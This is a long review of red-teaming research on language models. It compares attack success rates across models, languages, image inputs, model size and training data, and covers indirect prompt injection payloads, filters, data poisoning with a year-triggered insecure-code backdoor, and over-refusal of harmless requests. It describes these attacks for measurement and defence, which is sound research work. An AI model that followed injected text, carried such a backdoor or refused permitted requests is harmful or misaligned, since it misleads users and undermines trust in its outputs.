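In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) tested four models that accept images as well as text. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of harmful prompts. Each pair used the same strategy, once in text alone and once with an image. All four models received all 726 prompts, and 17 annotators rated the 2,904 responses for harm.

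Their regression had terms for the model, the modality (text alone or text with an image), the attack strategy, the type of harm, the way of combining image and text, and the interaction between model and modality. It also had random effects for prompts and for the participants, who rated the responses. The variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants. A prompt one standard deviation more effective than average would raise a success rate of 20% to about 63%, while a participant one standard deviation stricter would raise it only to about 33%.

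Van Doren and Ford had only four models, so they estimated a separate coefficient for each instead of a variance across models. The variance of the four models' average log-odds is about 3.9, so the choice of prompt mattered roughly as much as the choice of model.

Text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often overall, at 35% against 31%. That difference of four points is an average of very different effects:

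| Target model | With image | Text only | Change in log-odds without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | +2.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 14% | +1.16 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | +0.18 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | -1.00 |

GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus were about equally vulnerable to text-only attacks, but attacks with images succeeded more than five times as often on Qwen VL Plus. A buyer who compared only the text results would have missed this difference.

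The published standard errors are too small because the regression has no term for the individual response. Each response received about 16 ratings, and the regression treats them almost as if they came from 16 separate responses. If each response is counted once, the three-point difference for Pixtral could easily be chance. The differences for GPT-4o and Qwen are still several standard errors from zero and point in opposite directions, so the evidence for an interaction remains strong.

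### The same attacks in Spanish

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models from the same four developers and added Mexican Spanish. Professional translators translated the 363 scenarios, and each model was tested on every scenario in both languages, with and without an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses, giving 52,272 ratings. Any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack.

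The researchers fitted a Bayesian mixed-effects model with random terms for the 363 stimuli and 18 raters. It allowed the effect of language to vary with the model, modality and attack strategy. On the log-odds scale, the variance between stimuli was about 3.0 (a standard deviation of 1.74), while the variance between the four models' averages was about 1.4, so the prompt mattered more than the model in this study.

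| Target model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Average | 27.8% | 22.6% |

Pixtral was the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Ford and colleagues point out that if the Spanish raters had been more lenient towards all models, every model's rate would have fallen, so uniform leniency cannot explain why Qwen's rose while Pixtral's fell. Leniency towards the kind of answer Pixtral gives could explain it, however, and the regression has no term for raters who treat models differently.

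Pixtral's 19-point lead over Qwen in English is far too large to be chance. In Spanish, it trails by less than four points, or about one and a half standard errors if each response counts once. The gap clearly closed in Spanish, but the evidence that it reversed is weaker than the paper's narrow intervals suggest. Ford and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training that relies on English feedback, but they could not examine that training because they could reach the models only through the developers' interfaces.

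### Weakness to one kind of payload

An attack's success can also depend on what the attacker wants the model to do. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, the study of instructions hidden in industrial documents, tested five payloads on five models in 3,000 trials. The table shows the two most resistant models. The paper calls the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. The 63% for GPT-4o is calculated from its published average.

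| What the hidden text asks for | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Override the original instructions | 0% | 30% |
| Break the required format | 1% | 46% |
| Leak information | 2% | 40% |
| Leave information out | 5% | 63% |
| Falsify information | 45% | 100% |

Attacks on Claude succeed 10.7% of the time on average, but Claude almost always resists four of the payloads and fails almost half the time on the fifth, falsification. The researchers suggest that falsification works because hidden text saying that a fact is wrong and should be changed resembles the ordinary corrections users often ask for.

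A constant difference in log-odds between these two models could explain what looks like a strong model-by-attack interaction. If Claude's log-odds of failing were always 4 lower than GPT-4o's, GPT-4o's rates for the first four payloads would predict 0.8%, 1.5%, 1.2% and 3.0% for Claude, close to the rates in the table. Claude's 45% for falsification would predict 98% for GPT-4o, close to the observed 100%. Falsification may therefore be the strongest payload, and Claude the more resistant model against every payload. Anyone deploying Claude would still need to know that falsification succeeded against it 45% of the time.

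An interaction is easier to demonstrate when researchers know what protection is at work. *Beyond Instruction Override* fixed the harmful outcome in each of 90 cases and varied the kind of planted text used to bring it about. Some attacks told the agent what to do, while others misstated a rule, a fact or the meaning of a figure. Averaged over five models, direct instructions succeeded 15.0% of the time and attacks that misstated a figure's meaning succeeded 12.4% of the time. When the researchers added a filter that detects and removes suspicious text, direct instructions fell to 2.4% but attacks that misstated a figure's meaning fell only to 9.5%, making them the more successful of the two. On the two models examined in detail, the filter completely removed about 80% of the direct instructions but only about 30% of the attacks that misstated facts or the meaning of figures. A model that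 had learned in training to spot little besides commands would presumably show the same pattern.

Even the role a user gives a model can change its resistance to attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that role prompts shared by users changed a 14% attack success rate by between -10 and +50 percentage points. The same role could raise the success rate for one combination of model and attack and lower it for another.

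### How far a ranking carries over to other tests

Psychologists developed generalizability theory for exams and ratings. It uses variance components to estimate whether test-takers would keep their rankings on a different set of tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied it to six language models and four safety benchmarks, which test for social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and poorly judged refusals. None of the benchmarks involves an attacker, but the method would work the same way with attacks in their place.

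Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, meaning software that organises a model's work into several steps. The theory treats these four setups and the four benchmarks as samples from larger sets. The generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × benchmark)/*n*ᵇ + σ²(model × scaffold)/*n*ˢ + σ²(rest)/(*n*ᵇ*n*ˢ)],

where *n*ᵇ and *n*ˢ are the numbers of benchmarks and setups. The difficulty of a benchmark doesn't appear in the formula because it affects all models alike. G runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the correlation to expect between two overall scores for the same models, each built from a fresh selection of benchmarks and setups.

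Gringras had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro because it had no valid sycophancy results, so the calculation rests on five models. The model-by-benchmark interaction accounted for 58.8% of the random variance, and G was 0.251. The estimated variance of the models' general safety was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. With that variance, a G of 0.251 implies an error of about 4.5 points in each model's overall score, which is larger than the differences between models it is meant to measure.

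In another analysis of the same study, the model-by-benchmark interaction accounts for only 1.9% of the variance. That analysis divides up the variance in individual responses, and 77.6% of it is among responses with the same model, setup and benchmark. Most of that variation averages out over hundreds of questions, but the interaction doesn't, because a model that is weak on one benchmark stays weak on it however many questions it answers.

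The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. If G were 0, a model's rank would depend entirely on which benchmarks the evaluator picked. If G were close to 0.879, the overall score would rank models about as consistently as a good exam ranks pupils. The data therefore can't establish that the score is reliable or rule out that models have a general level of safety. Gringras concludes that the score should not decide whether a model is deployed, which is reasonable because anyone who relies on a score needs evidence that it works.

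More questions would do little to narrow the interval, because it comes from resampling the five models with replacement, and an average resample contains only three or four different models. The estimate also changes a lot with small changes to the data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and zero before Gringras removed faulty records. In each case the interval still began at zero.

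Models can still be compared on a particular test. On the same sycophancy questions, a scaffold that splits a task into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The formula also shows how many tests an overall score needs. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for twelve benchmarks and eight setups. For attacks, if the only error comes from the model-by-attack interaction, averaging over *n* attacks gives

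G = *nr*/(1 + (*n* - 1)*r*),

with *r* as defined above. If *r* is 0.25, four attacks give a G of 0.57 and twelve give 0.80. These figures assume that the attacks are a fair sample of the ones that matter. Twelve variants of one trick would mostly measure resistance to that trick.

### Models and attacks on one scale

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where pupils may answer different questions and examiners still need to compare them. In safety testing, the target model takes the place of the pupil, each harmful prompt is an item, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the standard two-parameter version, in which the probability that model *i* responds safely to item *j* is

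1/(1 + e^(-*a*ⱼ(θᵢ - *b*ⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the model's safety ability and *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty. A high *b*ⱼ means even fairly safe models tend to fail. The discrimination *a*ⱼ measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and when they are equal, the attack succeeds half the time.

Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 2, and two attacks have difficulties of -1 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1. The weaker attack succeeds 27% of the time on the less safe model and 5% on the safer one. The stronger attack succeeds 73% of the time on the less safe model and 27% on the safer one. If every attack has the same discrimination, this item response model is the mixed-effects model without the interaction term.

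The shared scale is most useful when the table of results has gaps. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example in which a system with an ability of 2 is tested only on items of difficulty 1, and a system with an ability of -0.5 only on items of difficulty -1.5. Both pass 73% of the time. Item response theory can distinguish them if enough other systems have been tested on both sets of items.

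Kang simulated security products that had faced only two-thirds of the attacks, and some weak products had faced only easy ones. Ranking the products by plain average gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while item response theory recovered the true ranking perfectly. When every simulated product faced every attack, both methods recovered it perfectly. Kang generated the data from the same formula that item response theory assumes, so the simulation shows how well the method can work when that formula is true.

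As long as *a*ⱼ is positive, a higher θ makes a safe response more likely on every item, so a single scale puts the models in the same order for every attack. Real attacks may not follow that order. A single scale can't represent the two-by-two table at the start of this section, whatever values the parameters take. The method also assumes that a model's results on different items are independent once θ is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption fails when items depend on some further shared factor. Prompts built from the same jailbreak template would be an obvious example.

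In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for a common scale across eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then checked how many underlying factors could explain the results of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

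A single scale fails partly for reasons that have little to do with attacks. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal, and models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, which one of the benchmarks counts as an error. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so a model that was weak on one was usually weak on the other. The third factor may partly reflect scoring, because the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two of the eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by matching set phrases.

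A single scale can fail even within one benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench requests. They compared describing each model by a single ability with describing it by three, for direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the responses and measured how well each version predicted them. Log-loss (lower is better) was 0.470 with one ability and 0.258 with three, so the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from 0.63 to 0.77.

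That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using three abilities. When the researchers used a single ability but gave each item a minimum chance of a safe response, the log-loss fell to 0.322. Much of the apparent need for extra abilities therefore came from the shape of the curve, although three abilities still predicted better.

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning, where models of equal estimated ability from different developers pass an item at different rates. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic and found several such items. Most of the differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on ability to handle the relevant kind of request instead of overall ability. Two models may have the same overall score because one is better at refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and the other is better at refusing direct requests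 for harm.

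## Are larger or more capable models harder to attack?

Size is the easiest moderator to test, because developers of open models publish the number of parameters. Capability, meaning how well a model does on tests of knowledge and reasoning, tends to rise with size, but a well-trained small model can outscore a poorly trained large one. Studies disagree about whether either protects a model. In some, attack success falls as size increases, while in others it rises or stays the same. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' choice of models and attacks.

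### Early findings of no consistent effect

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It found no correlation between model size and attack success within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Attack success differed greatly between families, and the researchers concluded that training data and training methods affect it far more than size does.

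Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were an exception, since attacks on the largest models succeeded more often. These attacks counted as successful only if the model produced the actual text, which small models may not have been able to do. For all other requests, a clear attempt to comply counted as a success, even if the answer was wrong. A judge that requires a competent answer can make small models look safer than they are.

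Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used simpler tasks to cover a much wider range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained each model to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and not spam. The models ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters in Pythia, a family built for research, and from 0.5 to 14 billion in Qwen2.5. An attack succeeded if adding text to a correctly sorted example made the model sort it wrongly.

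For these classifiers, which had no safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the ASR fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, the ASR was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

The chat versions of Qwen2.5, which did have safety training, gave a clearer result. Attacks that tried to get answers to harmful questions succeeded less often with every increase in size. Without an attack, the smallest model refused about 56% of these questions and the largest refused 98%. Howe and colleagues counted only the questions that a model refused without an attack, so this difference does not directly explain the trend.

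They suggest that size helps because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. In a separate experiment, they repeatedly attacked the classifiers and trained them on the attacked texts. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of this training to reach a given ASR, although they used more computing power overall. But larger models that began with an advantage kept it without extending it, so the results only partly support this explanation.

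### A steep fall in 2026

Anidipta Pal's *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, the source of the twelve success rates in the section on chance, reports a much stronger trend. In the Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 70.8% for the smallest model to 12.6% for the largest.

Ten of the twelve models have published sizes. A meta-regression of their log-odds on the logarithm of size gives

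log-odds = 0.53 - 0.98 × log₁₀(billions of parameters).

Each tenfold increase in size is therefore associated with a fall of about 1 in the log-odds of a successful attack, or about 62% in the odds. The slope has a standard error of 0.19 and a 95% confidence interval from -1.41 to -0.55. Size explains 77% of the variance between the ten log-odds and 75% of the heterogeneity, as measured by the fall in τ² from 1.21 to 0.30.

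The table compares the observed rates with those that the equation predicts. The last column comes from a check on the judge, explained below.

| Target model | Parameters (billions) | Observed ASR | Predicted ASR | ASR minus incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 70.8% | 70% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 65.6% | 63% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 65.2% | 56% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 53.8% | 52% | 36.4% |
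| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 25.4% | 49% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 51.2% | 43% | 38.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 41.0% | 25% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 17.4% | 22% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 12.6% | 22% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 12.0% | 10% | 11.2% |

Eight of the ten predictions are within 10 percentage points of the observed attack success rate, but a model's size still leaves a lot of uncertainty about its vulnerability. For another model with 7 billion parameters, the 95% prediction interval for attack success runs from about 17% to 74%.

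The larger models in Pal's study were safer under attack mainly because they already complied with fewer harmful requests without a jailbreak. On the plain harmful requests, the same regression has a slope of -0.79, about four-fifths of the slope under attack. Adding the jailbreak prompts raised the log-odds by between 1.7 and 2.9 for every model. The average increase was 2.33 for the six smallest models and 2.00 for the others, but this gap would almost disappear if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies.

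### What else changed with size

The small models ran locally in compressed form, and the larger ones ran on hosted services. Compression can weaken refusals, and hosted services may add filters or use different sampling settings. A regression using only the label "local" or "hosted" explains 61% of the variance between the ten log-odds.

When the regression includes both size and the hosting label, the slope for size barely changes, at -1.02, but its standard error rises from 0.19 to 0.46, and the 95% interval runs from -2.10 to 0.07. Size is still the better predictor, but hosting could account for much of the trend. Running the same model under both kinds of hosting would help to separate the two effects, and Pal calls this the decisive test that the study lacked.

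Two pairs of models avoid the problem, because each pair shares a generation, a form of compression and the same or similar settings. The log-odds fall by 0.73 per tenfold increase in size between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and by 1.03 between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both falls are too large to be chance. The fall from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B is much steeper, at 1.96 per tenfold increase, but the models also change from local to hosted at that step.

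However, the comparisons within the two local pairs depend on the judge. The smallest models often gave incoherent replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. These made up 31.1% of replies from Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 1.4% from Qwen2.5-72B. A judge may count such a reply as a success if it contains harmful fragments. As a stress test, Pal subtracted each model's share of incoherent replies from its ASR, as shown in the last column of the table. This shrinks the gap between the two small Qwen models from 19.6 points to 0.8, and the gap between the two small Llama models from 11.8 points to 4.5. Chance could explain either remaining gap.

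Repeating the regression on the last column reduces the slope to -0.58 and the variance explained to 58%. The subtraction removes too much, since the judge probably never counted many of the incoherent replies as successes. The large models also remain clearly safer than most of the small ones. But the size of the trend, and whether it exists among the smallest models, depends on how the judge treats incoherent replies.

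Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral fit the trend worst. Phi has about half the ASR expected for its size, and a lower ASR than Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly twice as large. Earlier work found the Phi family to be among the better-aligned small models, and Phi was also the only local model that always chose the most likely next word. Mixtral is much more vulnerable than expected for a model with 47 billion parameters. It uses only about 13 billion of them for any one word, and the equation predicts an ASR of 36% for a model of that size, close to the observed 41%. But Mixtral is also the oldest of the models, so dated safety training could be the reason instead.

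### Within families and between them

A regression across many models mixes two slopes. The within-family slope describes what happens when one developer makes a larger version of the same model. The between-family slope describes whether families of larger models tend to be safer than families of smaller ones. In this invented example, the two slopes have opposite signs:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | ASR |
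|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% |
| A | 10 | 60% |
| B | 10 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 20% |

In both families, a tenfold increase in size adds 0.81 to the log-odds of attack success. But family B is larger on average and much safer, so a regression that ignores family has a slope of -0.49. Family B is the better choice for a buyer comparing the four models, but the developer of family A shouldn't expect a version with 100 billion parameters to be safer than the existing ones.

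To isolate the within-family slope, researchers give each family *f* its own starting level:

log-odds = α_f + β × log₁₀(size).

In Pal's data, the slope is -1.30 within Qwen and -1.21 within Llama, both steeper than the overall -0.98. Differences between families therefore did not create the trend, though each within-family slope is based on only three models.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, found the opposite in most of the model families they tested. Their attacks succeeded more often against larger models in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2, and less often only in Llama 3. They argue that jailbreaks exploit a model's usefulness to undermine its safety. A larger model is more useful, so the same safety training may protect it less.

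They attribute the exception to the models' ages. The large Llama 3 model's training data runs to December 2023 and the small one's only to March 2023, so the large model may also have had newer safety training. If so, even a comparison within a family can mix the effect of size with the effect of training. The results also depend on what counts as a family. Meng and colleagues treat Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 as separate families, while Pal combines a large model from the first with two small ones from the second.

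The kind of attack probably matters too. Pal used fixed, published jailbreak prompts, whereas Meng and colleagues used attacks that required the target to follow more elaborate instructions. Such an attack may fail on a small model because the model can't follow the instructions. Pal also cites a study of models derived from DeepSeek, in which an attack that searches for effective text succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion.

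Pal suggests four reasons for the disagreement with *HarmBench*: the attacks were different, the smallest models were much smaller, the Llama family mixed two generations, and the settings for choosing words were not the same for every model. The smaller models can't be the whole explanation, because the steepest part of the Qwen trend lies between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range *HarmBench* covered. Other possible explanations include the change from local to hosted models, the attacks, and the families themselves.

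Some findings of "no effect" don't conflict with Pal's. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that size did not significantly predict robustness (rank correlation -0.64, *p* = 0.12). But five of the seven models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so there was little variation in size from which to detect an effect.

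Applying the same regression to those seven models gives a slope of -1.08 per tenfold increase, slightly steeper than the -0.98 in Pal's data. Its standard error is about 1.5, so the 95% interval runs from roughly -5 to +3. Seven models are too few to tell whether greater size makes models much harder to attack, makes no difference, or makes them easier to attack, so a *p*-value above 0.05 does not show that size is irrelevant.

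The same study also shows how easily a judge can create a false pattern among models of the same size. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which looked like a decline in safety between generations. With a language model as judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule-based judge searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, and it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successful attacks because they used curly apostrophes.

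### The gap between attacker and target

How hard a model is to attack may depend less on its own capability than on how that capability compares with the attacker's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so they would agree to act as attackers, and paired them with 29 targets in more than 600 combinations. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human persuasion, with 50 harmful requests and up to 25 attempts at each. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

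Capability here means the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Targets with higher scores were harder to attack, and their ASR fell quickly once they exceeded the best attacker's score of about 62%.

To describe this pattern, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap as the difference between the two scores on the log-odds scale:

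δ = logit(attacker's score) - logit(target's score),

where logit is another name for log-odds. They then fitted a line for each target, with the log-odds of success rising as δ rises. The median line across most of the targets is

log-odds of success = 1.73δ - 0.79.

For an attacker that scores 62%, the line gives these success rates:

| Target's score | Gap δ | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
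| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 85% | -1.25 | 5% |

The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence about targets. Each target faced many attackers, so the target's own training can't explain why some attackers did better than others against it. But the targets differed in safety training as well as capability, and newer models often have more of both. Panfilov and colleagues mention the amount of computing power spent on safety training as a possible alternative measure, but developers rarely disclose it.

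Four of the 29 targets, three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3, were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. Capability explained 83% of the variance in vulnerability only after the researchers excluded these four. Llama 2 is known for sometimes refusing harmless requests, and the smaller Llama 3 appears to have been trained on attacks. Intensive safety training can therefore outweigh a lack of capability, so a test score alone can't rank models by vulnerability.

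Panfilov and colleagues also used the median line to forecast how often human attackers will succeed. Assuming that a human expert would score 89.8% on the test, they predicted a success rate of about 11% against a target that scores 95%. The forecast uses a person's score on an academic test as a measure of skill at deception. It also assumes that attack methods stay the same, although Panfilov and colleagues found that better methods let attackers succeed against more capable targets. They also note that people reuse a newly discovered trick on later requests, which the automated attackers did not do.

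### Competitions with human attackers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports limited correlation between an AI agent's robustness and its size, its capability or the computing power it spends on reasoning. The data come from a public competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 to test some of the strongest models. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

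The argument rests partly on pairs of models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust. These pairs show that capability doesn't determine robustness, but they don't rule out an overall trend, and the paper reports a negative correlation between capability and attack success across all the models.

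A second competition gave a similar result for newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually also had to stay hidden from the user. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was -0.31, with a *p*-value of 0.3. The 95% interval for a correlation of that size in 13 models runs from about -0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with either a strong protective effect of capability or a weak harmful one. Hundreds of thousands of attempts made each model's rate precise, but the regression still had only 13 models.

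Capability did not explain some large differences in attack success. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

The pattern was more orderly within the Claude 4.5 family, where attack success fell as capability rose, from 1.3% on Haiku to 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. The comparison is slightly uneven because only Haiku could reason before answering. The researchers tested only Kimi K2 both with and without reasoning, and it was somewhat safer with it. Haiku might therefore have done worse without reasoning, which would have made the trend steeper. Still, three models from one developer can't show that capability itself was the cause.

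The researchers also repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model and on two that had not taken part. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This difference may overstate the improvement, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

More data should exist by now, since organisers had held the competition six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Combining the rounds would add many models to the regression. But the organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, so an analysis would have to separate improvements in the models from changes in the test.

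### When the attacker reaches the training data

Larger models may be more vulnerable to data poisoning, in which the attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data instead of sending it a deceptive prompt. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model further on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful, and measured how much more harmful its answers became on a scale from 0 to 1.

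The regression gave each model series its own starting level, so the slope measures the effect of size within a series. After five passes through data that included answers to harmful questions, the slope was 0.063 per unit of log size, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in size goes with an increase of about 0.15 in learned harmful behaviour. The slope was 0.040 for data with a political bias. It was 0.024 for data that taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, but that result could be due to chance.

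These slopes describe the change from before poisoning to after it, while most of the studies above measured the success rate itself. A large model could therefore start out safer and still lose more of its safety.

Gemma 2 was again an exception, because its larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour than its smaller ones. The effect remained after a statistical correction for having picked out the most unusual series. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the reversal may reflect the unusual vulnerability of that one model rather than a method that protects large ones.

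Their proposed explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested this after finding that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning in some settings. Howe and colleagues use the same property to explain why larger models benefit more from safety training. If they are right, larger models learn faster from their training data whether it trains them to refuse attacks or to help with them, so size has no fixed effect on safety.

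Larger datasets may not make poisoning harder either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data used to further train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. An attacker who can plant a fixed number of examples is therefore about as likely to succeed with a large dataset as with a small one.

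## Does training data explain which models fail?

*HarmBench* attributed most of the differences between model families to training data and training methods. The effects of the two are hard to separate using published models, because developers usually change both at once, often along with model size and design. Random choices during training may also contribute, but developers normally release the result of a single run, so nobody can see how a second run on the same data would have turned out.

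Chang, Kuo and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment on these questions in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026). They varied the pretraining data and the random choices separately while keeping the models' size, design and safety training the same.

### An experiment with 150 models

The study started from DataDecide, a public collection of models for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 data recipes, each a source of text with particular choices about filtering, mixing and removing duplicates. For each recipe, it has three models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in their random seed, which determines a model's initial parameter values and the order in which it reads the text.

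Chang and colleagues then gave all 75 models the same post-training, which combined instruction tuning and safety training. They did this twice for each model, with the training examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each of the 150 answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, or about 9.6 million responses in total. An attack counted as successful if the response was coherent and WildGuard, a language model that classifies responses, did not label it a refusal.

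Two models can have the same ASR and still fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed how often the models failed separately from which prompts made them fail. The data recipe mattered much more for the overall failure rate than for which prompts caused the failures.

### How often the models fail

The table splits the variance in average success rate between models into three parts. The standard deviations are in percentage points on the judge's scale. The main shares are corrected for the judge's false positives, but those in the last column, which come from a second judge, Qwen3Guard, are not.

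| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of variance | 95% interval | Share with second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 3.5 | 49% | 12% to 70% | 23% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 2.7 | 32% | 16% to 59% | 49% |
| Order of post-training examples | 2.1 | 19% | 11% to 37% | 28% |

The data recipe accounts for the largest share of the variance when WildGuard is the judge, but the intervals are too wide to establish that it ranks first, and the pretraining run ranks first with the second judge. For harmless requests, which a model should answer, the pretraining run accounts for 72% of the variance in refusals and the data recipe for 12%.

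Much of the data's apparent influence comes from one unusual recipe, which keeps only the 3% of documents that a quality filter rated highest. Models trained on it had an average ASR of 66%, while the other 24 recipes ranged from 46% to 58%. On the uncorrected rates, the data recipe accounts for 51% of the variance. Leaving out this one recipe would reduce that share to about 28%, assuming the other two variances stayed the same, and the pretraining run would have the largest share. The filter may make models more vulnerable, but a single recipe is weak evidence for a general effect of data.

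The differences are also small. Together, the three sources give a standard deviation of about 5 points, or 0.2 on the log-odds scale. By comparison, tau was about 1.2 for the twelve models in the section on chance, which differed in size, developer and safety training. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and judges, but the choice between these 25 recipes seems to explain little of the spread among models people actually use.

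Even so, random variation between runs can mislead a researcher who compares two datasets. In 23.4% of comparisons, testing one model from each recipe contradicts the ranking based on all six models per recipe. One model's rate is typically 3.4 points from its recipe's long-run average. Averaging three pretraining runs reduces that error to 2.0 points.

### Which prompts make them fail

Chang and colleagues calculated each prompt's success rate on each model, then measured how closely these rates correlated between pairs of models. Correlation doesn't depend on the average success rate, so two models' rates can correlate perfectly even if attacks succeed more often on one of them.

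Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a prompt's success rate, and this noise lowers the correlation even between identical models. To correct for it, the researchers split each model's responses to every prompt into two halves and correlated the two sets of rates. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full set of responses is

ρ = 2*h*/(1 + *h*).

They then divided the observed correlation between models A and B by √(ρ_A × ρ_B). In an early batch of twelve models, reliability was about 0.945. The correction raised the correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for copies of the same pretraining run, and from 0.767 to 0.811 for different runs on the same data.

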